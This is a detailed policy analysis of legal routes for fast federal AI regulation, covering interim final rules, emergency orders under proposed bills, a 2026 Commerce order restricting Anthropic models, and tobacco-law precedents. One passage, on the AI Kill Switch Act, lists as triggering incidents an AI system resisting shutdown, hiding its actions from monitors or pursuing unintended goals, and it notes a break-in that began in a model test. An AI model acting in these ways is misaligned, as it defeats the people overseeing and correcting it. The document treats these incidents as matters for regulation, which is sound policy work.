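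An agency can lose in court if it lacks evidence for an interim rule. In September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck drivers, cited public safety when it issued an interim rule restricting commercial licences for drivers who live permanently abroad. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the rule, partly because the agency had conceded that it lacked sufficient evidence of a link between a driver's home country and safety. An AI office could make a similar concession in an honest cost-benefit analysis, and a developer's lawyers would probably quote it.

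Courts sometimes accept that advance notice would itself cause harm, as in the 1970s, when companies that knew a price freeze was coming could have raised their prices first. But the D.C. Circuit refused to assume that developers would rush to build gas pipelines before stricter rules arrived, because pipelines take a long time to plan. An AI company could release a finished model in days, so the office would have a better argument than the pipeline regulator, though it would still need evidence that someone planned to release one before the rule took effect. Judges can disagree about such predictions. In the truck-licence case, Judge Henderson dissented because she expected a surge of applicants before the agency could finish an ordinary rule, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

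#### Deadlines and delay

Courts seldom accept a statutory deadline alone as a reason to skip public comment. Congress sets deadlines knowing that the APA normally requires agencies to take comments, and under the APA a later statute changes those procedures only if it does so expressly. If a short deadline were enough, an agency could also avoid comment by waiting until the deadline was close.

Courts doubt claims of emergency when the agency has been slow to respond. Several have rejected good cause after delays of six to eight months, and the Ninth Circuit did so after the aviation regulator waited two years. The Supreme Court did not object to the health department taking two months to prepare its vaccination rule. An AI office responding to a dangerous incident would probably need to act within a few months.

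A deadline can help establish good cause when combined with other facts. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the D.C. Circuit accepted good cause where Congress had ordered several complicated rules in a short time and the agency had three full-time employees to write them. The FRONTIER Act's new office is in quite a similar position. But the same court later criticised a decision that had relied on *Petry*, so it would be risky to base the country's main AI safety rule on this argument.

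### The military and foreign affairs exemption

Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function, so the agency need not find an emergency. Agencies rarely use this exemption for major rules. GAO found that they used it for only three of the 116 major interim rules they issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025.

A recent case suggests that courts will keep the foreign affairs exception narrow. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued an interim rule under which many people facing deportation would have lost their appeals as a matter of course. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz 2026) explains that a federal district judge in Washington rejected the foreign affairs argument because it would have covered essentially any immigration rule. The judge vacated the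 parts of the rule that required public comment, and the government has appealed.

The same objection would apply to an AI office that described safety frameworks as a matter of national security. Nearly every rule about frontier AI could be tied to the risk that a foreign government steals model weights or that a model helps someone build a weapon. The exemption would be a much better fit for a rule on sharing test results with allied governments.

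### How often agencies skip the proposal

Agencies often publish final rules without first proposing them. GAO found in 2012 that they had done so for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules published between 2003 and 2010. O'Connell had earlier found that the practice grew across many agencies between 1983 and 2003, and took this as a sign that notice and comment was burdensome. GAO published a newer count in August 2026.

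| | GAO, 2012 | GAO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules examined | 123 major rules with no proposal, 2003–2010 | 116 major interim rules with no proposal, 2013–2025 |
| Cited good cause | 92 | 82 |
| Cited permission in another statute | 38 | 53 |
| Asked for comments | 77 | 115 |
| No later final rule | 26 of the 77 that asked for comments | 64 of 116 |

The older sample includes rules that agencies called "final" or "notices" from the start. Many of these left the agency little to decide, which helps explain why agencies asked for comments on fewer of them. The newer sample covers the pandemic, when use of interim rules jumped. In ordinary years, agencies issued ten or fewer major interim rules.

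More than half of the newer interim rules have no final version. Some were temporary, and agencies may still finalize a few of the recent ones. But an agency has little reason to spend staff time replacing a rule that is already binding. When agencies did issue final versions, they documented their consideration of the comments in 49 of 52 cases.

In *Access Denied*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Minovi (2025) found that six science agencies issued roughly 600 rules in the first half-year of the second Trump administration, 182 of them without a comment period. Minovi treats this as an attack on public participation. The share, about 30%, is lower than GAO's figure for ordinary rules two decades ago, although it does not measure how important the rules were.

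About 70% of the rules in GAO's older sample involved federal payments, such as disaster aid or Medicare. Companies rarely sue to stop a payment, so the record may make interim rules look safer than they would be for a regulator imposing new duties.

### Chemical plants: a quick rule and a long queue

Chemical-plant security is a closer precedent, because Congress told a young department to make private companies guard against a catastrophic risk. The Homeland Security Appropriations Act of 2007, signed on October 4, 2006, gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue interim final rules setting security standards for high-risk plants.

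The department published draft text in late December and took comments until early February. It released the interim rule on April 2, 2007, two days before the deadline, and the rule took effect on June 8. The department did not finish the list of chemicals that determined which plants had to report until that November.

The department could issue the rule quickly partly because it left much of the work for later. Each high-risk plant had to submit its own security plan, and the statute barred the department from rejecting a plan because it lacked a particular security measure. Officials therefore had to judge thousands of different plans against general standards, and by late 2011 they had approved none. In 2013 Congress's auditors estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to review the roughly 3,100 plans still waiting. Reviews later sped up, but the programme's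 legal authority lapsed in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew it.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing of verifiers could face a similar delay. An interim rule might set out the application procedure within 180 days, but the office could still take years to approve the first verifier's plan, and the duty to hire a verifier would not take effect until then.

### Health insurance in 2010

President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act on March 23, 2010, and several of its protections applied to insurance plan years beginning on or after September 23. Between May and July, the health, labour and treasury departments issued interim final rules on coverage for adult children, pre-existing conditions, preventive care and other subjects. The Cato Institute points out that the departments issued the preventive-care rule before the government had listed it on its regulatory agenda.

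Provisions linked to a 1996 health-insurance law let each department's secretary issue any interim final rules the secretary considers appropriate. That wording was broad enough to cover the duties Congress added 14 years later in the Affordable Care Act, so the act's drafters did not need a new clause to authorize these rules.

The departments were much slower to answer the public. They received 4,627 comments on the rule that defined a pre-existing condition and had published no response by mid-2012. Officials told GAO that about 4,100 concerned a single point and that the departments had used the comments in later guidance. The departments issued the final rule in November 2015, more than five years after the interim one. By contrast, they amended their rule on appeals against insurers within a year, in response to comments, and reduced its costs.

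### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the AI Diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Under the rule, eighteen close partners could buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out, and most others faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the FRONTIER Act would use.

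The bureau issued this interim final rule without having to show good cause. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the APA's rulemaking procedure and its provisions on court review. The rule took effect immediately, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until May 15.

On May 13, 2025, before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Because export control rules are exempt from notice-and-comment requirements, the Biden administration could issue the rule without proposing it first, and the Trump administration could abandon it without a public procedure. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security used an interim rule again for its November 2026 limits on remote access to chips.

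Export law is therefore the fastest federal route to a binding rule about AI. The government can use it to control who outside the country gets chips or model weights, but it would be a poor basis for requiring an American company to publish a safety framework.

An interim rule from an ordinary regulator should last longer, since the agency normally needs notice and comment to repeal it. In April 2025 the president tried to weaken that protection by telling agencies to skip notice and comment, for good cause, when repealing rules they considered unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had relied on this theory, and they expect it to face serious legal trouble.

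### What courts do about a skipped comment period

If an agency wrongly skips the public comment period and does nothing to make up for it, courts usually vacate the rule. They rarely find the error harmless, because nobody can know what commenters would have said.

An agency that takes comments afterwards is in a much stronger position because of *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020). The case concerned a requirement, which grew out of the preventive-care rules, that most employers' health plans cover contraception. In October 2017 the first Trump administration issued interim rules that widened the exemptions for religious and moral objections, and it issued final versions in November 2018. The Third Circuit held that the later comments did not count because the agencies had not shown that they were really willing to change their minds. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It found that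 the interim rules had contained what the APA requires of a proposal, that the agencies had then taken comments and published final rules, and that any technical error was harmless.

Since then, agencies have been able to get challenges to interim rules dismissed by issuing the final rule before the court decides. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim rule to postpone pollution requirements for steel plants. Environmental groups sued that month, and the EPA issued its final rule in December. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in July 2026, after the plants had benefited from the postponement for a year. The judges wrote that they "could provide no meaningful relief" even if the EPA had lacked good cause.

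A challenger's best hope is a stay. In the truckers' case, the D.C. Circuit suspended the interim licence rule on November 13, 2025, about six weeks after publication. It then paused the case while the agency reviewed more than 8,000 comments (Transport Topics, *Appeals Court Pauses Challenge to FMCSA CDL Rule*). In February 2026 the agency issued a final rule that reaffirmed the interim one with minor changes (FMCSA, *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)*, 2026). The court refused to suspend the final rule (Carrier Atlas, *Court Denies Stay of Non-Domiciled CDL Rule, Case Moves to Oral Arguments*) and scheduled argument for September 2026.

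The final licence rule took effect on March 16, 168 days after the agency published the interim rule, which had in effect served as the proposal. So an existing agency that initially lost in court still had a binding rule in less time than the FRONTIER Act would allow.

*Little Sisters* protects an agency only if it replaces its interim rule with a final one, and more than half of major interim rules are never replaced. If an AI office had weak grounds for skipping advance comment and never replaced its interim rule, developers could argue years later that it should have taken comments first.

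### Speed against public input

Supporters of interim final rules can point out that the public still gets to comment and that agencies take those comments into account. In GAO's 2012 sample, agencies changed the text of 31 of the 51 rules they had followed up on, mostly in response to comments.

The same figure can support the critics, because companies had to obey the rules before they were improved. In September 2009 the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo, as a statute required. Almost two years later, after hearing from the public, it removed two of the requirements, which lowered the cost. Officials may also become reluctant to change a rule that is already in force. The truck-licence agency made only minor changes after 8,000 comments, which could mean that its rule needed little revision or that the agency was no longer open to changing it.

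The Administrative Conference has long accepted interim rules where prior comment is impracticable or against the public interest. Its recent recommendations, in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption*, concern how to involve the public even in those cases. For example, the Homeland Security Department's draft of December 2006 added about six weeks to the process and gave chemical companies a chance to object before the rule bound them.

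The harm from a mistake in an interim rule depends on what the rule requires. An AI office could fix a badly designed form for confidential incident reports, but if the rule made developers publish details that helped an attacker, no final rule could make those details secret again. The office should therefore be more willing to use interim rules to require confidential reports than to require publication. Skipping the proposal would mainly hurt safety groups, academics and small testing organisations, because large developers would get a private hearing either way.

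### Interim rules under the FRONTIER Act

Section 3(a) of the July text ties every regulation to section 553, so the good-cause exception would probably remain available. Section 553 withholds that exception when another statute requires notice or a hearing, and developers could argue that section 3(a) does so. That argument seems strained, since Congress is unlikely to cite the whole section if it means to exclude part of it, but a judge who wanted to stop a hasty rule might accept it.

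Showing good cause would be harder. If the office took 15 months, as the banking regulator did with its stablecoin rule, its requirements would arrive three months after the companies' deadline for publishing their frameworks. The office could argue that taking comments first would leave developers no time to prepare. Three departments and the government's personnel office made a similar argument in July 2021 for their interim rule on surprise medical bills, because the statute applied from the following January. But they also had express permission to issue interim rules, which the AI office would not have.

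Developers would answer that the statute makes the frameworks compulsory even if the office has not issued its requirements, so delaying them would not create an emergency. They would probably win that argument unless there had been a recent serious incident. An office relying on the July text would do better to invoke good cause only for a narrow rule that addresses a documented danger, and propose the rest in the ordinary way.

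### A clause that would authorise interim rules

Congress has exempted other agencies from notice and comment. In 2020 it told the Small Business Administration to write the rules for pandemic payroll loans without regard to the APA's notice requirements, and the first interim rule appeared six days after the president signed the law. The TSA's first fee rules rested on a similar exemption. The wording matters because courts have sometimes struggled to tell whether Congress meant a special procedure to replace notice and comment. In *Asiana Airlines v. FAA* (1998), the D.C. Circuit held that an instruction to publish an interim rule and then take comments was enough to show that intent, but that a strict deadline was not.

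A clause for the FRONTIER Act could read:

> (1) The Under Secretary shall issue the first regulations required by this section as interim final rules. Subsection (a) and the prior notice-and-comment requirements of section 553 do not apply to them, and the Under Secretary need not find good cause. (2) The Under Secretary shall post a draft of each interim rule and accept comments on it for 30 days, but need not answer them before issuing the rule. (3) An interim rule shall take effect 30 days after publication, even if it is a major rule. (4) Within one year of publishing an interim rule, the Under Secretary shall take further comments and issue a final rule that answers the significant ones. (5) The interim rule shall remain in force until the final rule takes effect.

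Paragraph 1 must mention subsection (a) because otherwise the bill would contain two conflicting instructions. Agencies avoid the 60-day wait for major rules by finding good cause, but this office would not make that finding, so the bill includes paragraph 3. Congress would also need to waive or postpone Paperwork Reduction Act approval for any reporting duties, because without a proposed rule the office would have no early opportunity to submit its forms.

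Some members of Congress would prefer an expiry date, and a bill in the last Congress would have ended most interim rules after 180 days unless the agency had begun an ordinary rulemaking. An expiry date would push an office to finish, but a new administration that disliked the rule could end it by waiting. Paragraph 5 therefore sets no expiry date and relies on the one-year deadline, which developers could ask a court to enforce.

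If the president signed the law on July 1, 2027, the interim rules would be due on December 28 and would take effect by January 27, 2028, far too early for the next Congress to disapprove them under the Congressional Review Act. The final rules would be due in late December 2028, so the next Congress could disapprove them. If it disapproved one, the interim version would arguably come back into force, because the Act treats a disapproved rule as though it had never taken effect. Repealing the interim rule as well would take an ordinary bill, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate.

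## Orders and security directives

An interim final rule lets an agency act without first waiting for comments, but officials still have to write a text that fits every company it covers. An order can name one company and bind it the day it arrives, as the Commerce Department's letter restricting two Anthropic models did on June 12, 2026. A new AI regulator with similar power could stop a dangerous model months before finishing a rule.

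### What the law asks of an order

An agency can issue a binding order only if a statute allows it. The APA adds few procedures unless the statute requires a formal hearing, although a court will still expect the agency to have reasons and evidence.

Constitutional due process ordinarily requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away something valuable. In an emergency, the government can act first if the company gets a hearing soon afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public, with a prompt hearing to follow.

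Congress often requires emergency orders to include a written finding of danger and an expiry date. The Constitution does not specifically require an expiry date, but without one an agency could use emergency orders to avoid ordinary rulemaking indefinitely.

### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

On May 7, 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the line for several days. The TSA, which is responsible for pipeline security, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks of the attack, it issued a security directive requiring about 100 of the most important operators to report cyberattacks to CISA within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator and check their defences against the guidelines.

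A second directive, issued in July, required specific protective measures and set deadlines for them. Operators complained that some of the measures were written for office computers and did not suit the machinery that runs a pipeline. A year later the TSA rewrote the directive to set goals and let each operator propose how to meet them. The TSA might have caught the problem if it had taken comments from the industry before issuing the first version.

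The TSA kept the directives in force by renewing them each year. It did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the first directive. The existing directives probably made a permanent rule less urgent. The proposal would also cover railways, transit systems and some bus companies.

### Crash reports from automated cars

On June 29, 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. The agency did not need a new regulation, because its statute already lets it demand information from companies while investigating safety defects. It did need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, and it used the emergency procedure.

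By mid-May 2022 the companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. The figures could not show which system was safest, because companies had put very different numbers of cars on the road and some could detect crashes better than others. But NHTSA was receiving reports within weeks, while a reporting rule would probably have taken a year or more.

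The agency could relax the order as easily as it had issued it. In April 2025, without first proposing the change for comment, it announced a looser version that gave companies five days to file the most urgent reports.

### The workplace vaccine standard

Congress lets OSHA issue an emergency temporary standard when workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. Such a standard is closer to a rule than an order because it binds a whole class of employers at once. It takes effect on publication and also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which OSHA is supposed to finish within six months.

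On November 5, 2021, OSHA used this power to require employers with at least 100 workers to have them vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested weekly. The standard covered about 84 million people. The Fifth Circuit suspended it the next day, and the Sixth Circuit, which received the combined cases, reinstated it in December. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked it 6–3. The majority held that Congress had told OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, and that the virus was a general risk people also faced at home, at school and at sports events. OSHA withdrew the standard that month.

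The Court noted that OSHA had used its emergency power nine times before. Challengers had taken six of those standards to court, and only one of the six had survived in full. Emergency powers work badly when an agency stretches them to cover a danger Congress did not clearly have in mind, which is a good reason for Congress to write an emergency power for AI before anyone needs it.

### Questioning AI developers in 2024

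The federal government has required AI developers to report information before. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interests of national defence. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected model weights and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

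The Bureau of Industry and Security sent out surveys in January 2024, within the deadline. It could move that fast without new legislation because the Defense Production Act already let it question companies about the industrial base, with criminal penalties for refusing to answer, and because it already had staff who ran such surveys.

A survey collects information only once, and the bureau wanted regular reports. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required AI developers and owners of computing clusters above set thresholds to report every quarter. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies at first. The comment period closed on October 11, 101 days before the change of president, and the bureau never issued a final rule. In those months it finished the AI Diffusion rule on chip exports, so it had staff who could write AI rules quickly but apparently assigned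 them to other work.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, lists the end of mandatory reporting among the early moves of his deregulatory approach to AI. A finished rule might not have survived long, but the new administration would have had to repeal it or openly decline to enforce it.

### The letter to Anthropic

The June 2026 letter shows how an order works when Congress has not written a procedure for it. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced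 AI Models* (2026), so the order cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the government's letter for giving no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a way around the model's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of this and that other public models could find the same software flaws. It complied with the directive despite these objections. Officials may have known more than they told the company, and no hearing was required to test either account.

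The legal basis was disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the authority plausible but the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Export rules cover the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into a chatbot never sees the weights or the code. The government could answer that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on enough of its replies. But Mayer Brown points out that the bureau's advisory opinions had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. The letter also restricted foreigners of every nationality under a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia.

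Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction three days later and lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Legion then dropped its case (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court ruled on whether the 18-day order was lawful, so the government could try the same legal theory again, though the next company might be more willing to fight.

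Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that even if the decision was justified, the government should not have had to improvise it from laws designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the July text would create such a process by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

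The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice beforehand and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too immediate to allow this, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly after issuing the order. The order would bind the developer as soon as it was served and expire after 45 days at most.

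The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the developer might not expect much sympathy, but the Secretary would have to give it all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that date. If the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1, 2028, and the developer asked for a hearing on March 11, the decision would be due by April 10 and the provisional order would lapse on April 15, leaving five days to issue the final order. A final order issued on April 15 would expire on July 14.

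The developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Both courts would have to act quickly, but the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days, let the order lapse and avoid ordinary review. The bill limits this by barring a second provisional order on the same facts, but even one 45-day order could hurt a developer if a rival released a better model in the meantime.

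The U.S. House of Representatives text would also extend the order to fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It sets civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and prison terms for wilful violations. It could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

Because the bill counts only risks of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, its threshold seems higher than whatever the government relied on in June. If the flaws Anthropic described were the only ones, a Secretary would struggle to justify an order based on them. But a method that reliably enabled serious cyberattacks could well meet the threshold.

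Section 8 needs no regulations, so the Secretary could use it on the day the president signed the law. But it would work better once the rules existed. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods for one, so an early order could rest on little more than the Secretary's judgement. Licensed verifiers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding it, but there would be no licensed verifiers until the office had written the licensing rule and approved an applicant.

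### The kill-switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It was still in committee on November 30, although Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

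| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" that has already occurred |
| Notice beforehand | Yes, unless the danger is too close | Not required |
| Challenge within the department | Hearing, decided within 30 days | Petition within 48 hours, answered within five days or deemed refused |
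| Court | District court in Washington, final orders only | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | None |
| Highest civil penalty | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The covered incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing goals its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The department could act on a much smaller disaster than Commerce could, but only after an incident had occurred.

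The bill would not cover some incidents. It excludes anything that occurs during structured testing, and the July break-in at Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. The government could argue that an attack on another company's computers was no longer part of the test. The bill also covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exempt the developer of a new model until the following January, when the government would probably know least about the model. The department could correct this in the rule updating the definitions, due 90 days after enactment.

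Another rule, also due in 90 days, would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut a system down. The emergency power does not formally depend on either rule, but an order to shut down only part of a system would be of little use if the company had never built the controls to do it.

If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they could conflict. Section 8 would be the only federal route for restricting a model over imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to it, and the kill-switch bill does not. Homeland Security would have to argue that a past incident is a different ground for restricting a model.

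### Why a regulator would still need rules

An emergency order depends on someone noticing the danger. In June, officials reportedly acted after an American company told them about a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. Next time, the developer may be the only one who knows. Rules on testing and incident reports would give the Secretary a steadier source of information than tips from competitors.

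Orders also give other companies little guidance. A developer preparing a release in late June knew that the government had withdrawn two of Anthropic's models, but could not have looked up which safeguards would be enough. Mayer Brown describes another developer that at first released its new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked, though no order required it to. A published standard would have let that developer work out its own position and limited what officials could ask for informally.

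Under Section 8, the Secretary could impose something like a temporary standard on a single company, because a restriction may be written to apply only while particular safeguards are absent. For example, an order might forbid release until the developer had installed a certain kind of monitoring. But each renewal needs a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not lawfully extend the requirement merely because it was sensible. The TSA had more room to extend its pipeline directives, because its statute lets its board ratify a directive beyond 90 days.

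Much of what a regulator would want from developers has nothing to do with emergencies. Bullock, for example, expects auditors to compete over who causes the least trouble if the law only requires audits to follow accepted practice and developers pay the auditors. He also points out that xAI has met California's transparency law with a bare and general safety framework. Neither problem would ever amount to an imminent catastrophe, so an emergency order could not address it, but a rule could set minimum standards for both.

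Orders that demand information are more promising for an office's first months. If Congress gave it a power like NHTSA's, the office could send the same questions to each of the largest developers soon after it opened and use the answers to write its proposed rule. It would not need Paperwork Reduction Act clearance if it asked fewer than ten developers. The developers would surely mark most of their answers confidential, though, and the office would then have to justify the rule publicly without disclosing those answers.

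## Standards written into the law itself

Congress can also put a requirement in the statute and set the date companies must start obeying it. The agency then has to enforce the requirement but not write it, so the start date does not depend on whether the agency has hired anyone. The federal tobacco law of June 2009 is a useful example because Congress used several methods in it, and some worked far better than others.

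### Duties that start without a rule

A self-executing duty must be detailed enough for a company to tell whether it applies and what to do, and the law must set a penalty and let an official seek it. If Congress gives no start date, the duty binds as soon as the president signs. A spending law signed on December 20, 2019, made it illegal for shops to sell tobacco to anyone under 21, and the ban applied that day because the law set no later date, according to FDA's *Prohibition of Sale of Tobacco Products to Persons Younger Than 21* (2024).

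Congress also told the FDA to update its regulations, which still gave the age as 18, within about nine months. The agency announced the new age in a banner on its website but did not immediately change the regulations, and The Regulatory Review's *FDA Announces Age Change for Tobacco Sales* (2020) described the resulting doubt about whether the new age had taken effect. The FDA published the updated regulations in August 2024, more than four and a half years after the law was signed, though the higher age had applied throughout that time.

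Congress also wanted shops to check the identification of anyone who looked younger than 30, up from 27, but it put this part of the 2019 law in the instructions to the FDA instead of in the ban itself. Shops therefore had no federal duty to make the extra checks until September 30, 2024.

A company that challenges a statute in court needs a constitutional argument. It cannot object that the government skipped public comment or gave poor reasons, as companies commonly do when they challenge rules. Tobacco companies made several constitutional arguments against the 2009 Tobacco Control Act, and the Sixth Circuit upheld most of the act in 2012. A new president cannot freeze a statutory duty, and repealing one takes an act of Congress.

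### Five methods in one tobacco law

President Obama signed the act on June 22, 2009.

| Requirement | What Congress did | When it first bound companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on flavoured cigarettes | Wrote the ban and its date into the act | September 2009, after 3 months |
| Limits on selling and marketing to young people | Ordered the FDA to reissue a rule from 1996 | June 2010, after 12 months |
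| New warnings on smokeless tobacco | Wrote the wording and the date into the act | June 2010, after 12 months |
| New warnings on cigarettes | Wrote the wording, but made it wait for a rule on pictures | Not yet, after 17 years |
| Controls on e-cigarettes and cigars | Let the FDA extend the act by rule | August 2016, after 7 years |

#### Flavoured cigarettes

The U.S. Congress's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* banned cigarettes with a "characterizing flavor" other than tobacco or menthol. The act gave examples, such as clove and strawberry, but did not define the term. The FDA did not need a definition to start enforcing the ban, which Felberbaum (2009) reported in *FDA ban on flavored cigs takes effect* was among the first visible signs of the agency's new authority.

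The ban on flavoured cigarettes was easy to impose. ABC News' *Flavored Cigarette Ban Takes Effect* gives one expert's estimate that these cigarettes had only 1% of the market, and the companies that sued over the act's marketing limits did not challenge the ban. Menthol cigarettes, which sold far better, stayed legal.

The FDA could still ban menthol by rule, and it proposed to do so in 2022. President Biden's White House delayed the final version (Associated Press, *Trump administration has withdrawn a federal rule which would have phased out*, 2025), and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal on January 21, 2025, its second day (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, *Into the Ashtray*, 2025). Congress's exemption for menthol has lasted 17 years, whereas its ban on the minor flavours took effect within three months.

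#### The 1996 marketing rule

In 1996 the FDA issued a rule against selling and advertising tobacco to children, after reading more than 700,000 comments. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that the agency had no authority over tobacco. When Congress later granted that authority, Senator Edward Kennedy argued that "it makes no sense to require FDA to reinvent the wheel".

Congress therefore ordered the FDA to republish the old text with a few listed changes. FDA's *Section 102 of the Tobacco Control Act* reproduces the order, which treated the rule as complying with every law on rulemaking procedure and exempted it from the Congressional Review Act. The FDA was supposed to publish the rule about 180 days after the act was signed but took 270. The delay didn't change when companies had to comply, because Congress had fixed the effective date at one year after the signing.

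Congress could exempt the rule from the APA but not from the First Amendment, and some of the rule's text no longer fitted the law. The Supreme Court had struck down similar state limits on outdoor advertising in 2001, so the FDA left its own limits out and asked the public for ideas. According to the FDA's 2010 notice, a federal judge in Kentucky had also barred the agency from enforcing another section against the companies that sued. That section restricted most tobacco advertising to black text on a white background.

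A new AI regulator would have no finished federal rule to reissue. Congress could order it to publish the Bureau of Industry and Security's unfinished 2024 proposal on reporting requirements, but no agency has responded to the public comments on that proposal.

#### Warnings on the packet

The 2009 Tobacco Control Act sets the exact wording of four warnings for smokeless tobacco and nine for cigarettes. FDA's *Section 204 of the Tobacco Control Act* shows that the smokeless tobacco warnings took effect 12 months after enactment, with no rule needed.

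Congress told the FDA to choose pictures for the cigarette warnings by rule within two years. The effective date of the nine warning sentences also depends on that rule. Under the FDA's *Section 201 of the Tobacco Control Act*, the whole section takes effect 15 months after the FDA issues the picture rule.

The FDA issued that rule on deadline, on June 22, 2011. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in 2012 on free-speech grounds, and the agency did not propose another until August 2019. In the final version, issued in March 2020, the agency kept two of Congress's nine sentences and wrote nine of its own.

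Tobacco companies sued again. In August 2025 a federal judge in Georgia vacated the rule because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the comment period. In a separate case, *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, the Fifth Circuit kept the rule suspended because the FDA probably had no power to require more warnings than the nine listed in the law (Willett, 2026). FDA's *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* confirms that the agency cannot enforce the rule while the two orders stand. American cigarette packets still carry warnings that Congress wrote in 1984.

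The pictures were always likely to be challenged in court. But if Congress had given the written warnings their own effective date, as it did for smokeless tobacco, cigarette companies would probably have been printing them since 2010 while the courts considered the pictures.

#### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes were new to the American market in 2009, when Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act. The act covered cigarettes and a few other products directly and let the FDA add the rest by rule. The agency published that rule on May 10, 2016, after e-cigarettes had become popular with teenagers.

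Congress itself closed a later gap much faster. Some companies had switched to nicotine made in a laboratory, which the law's tobacco-based definition did not cover. A spending law enacted on March 15, 2022, extended the definition to nicotine from any source, and the change took effect 30 days later.

### Borrowing standards from industry

Congress can also tell a new agency to adopt standards that industry bodies have already written, as it did for workplaces in 1970. That law, reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, gave the Secretary of Labor two years to adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus" standards without following the APA. He had to leave out any that would not improve safety.

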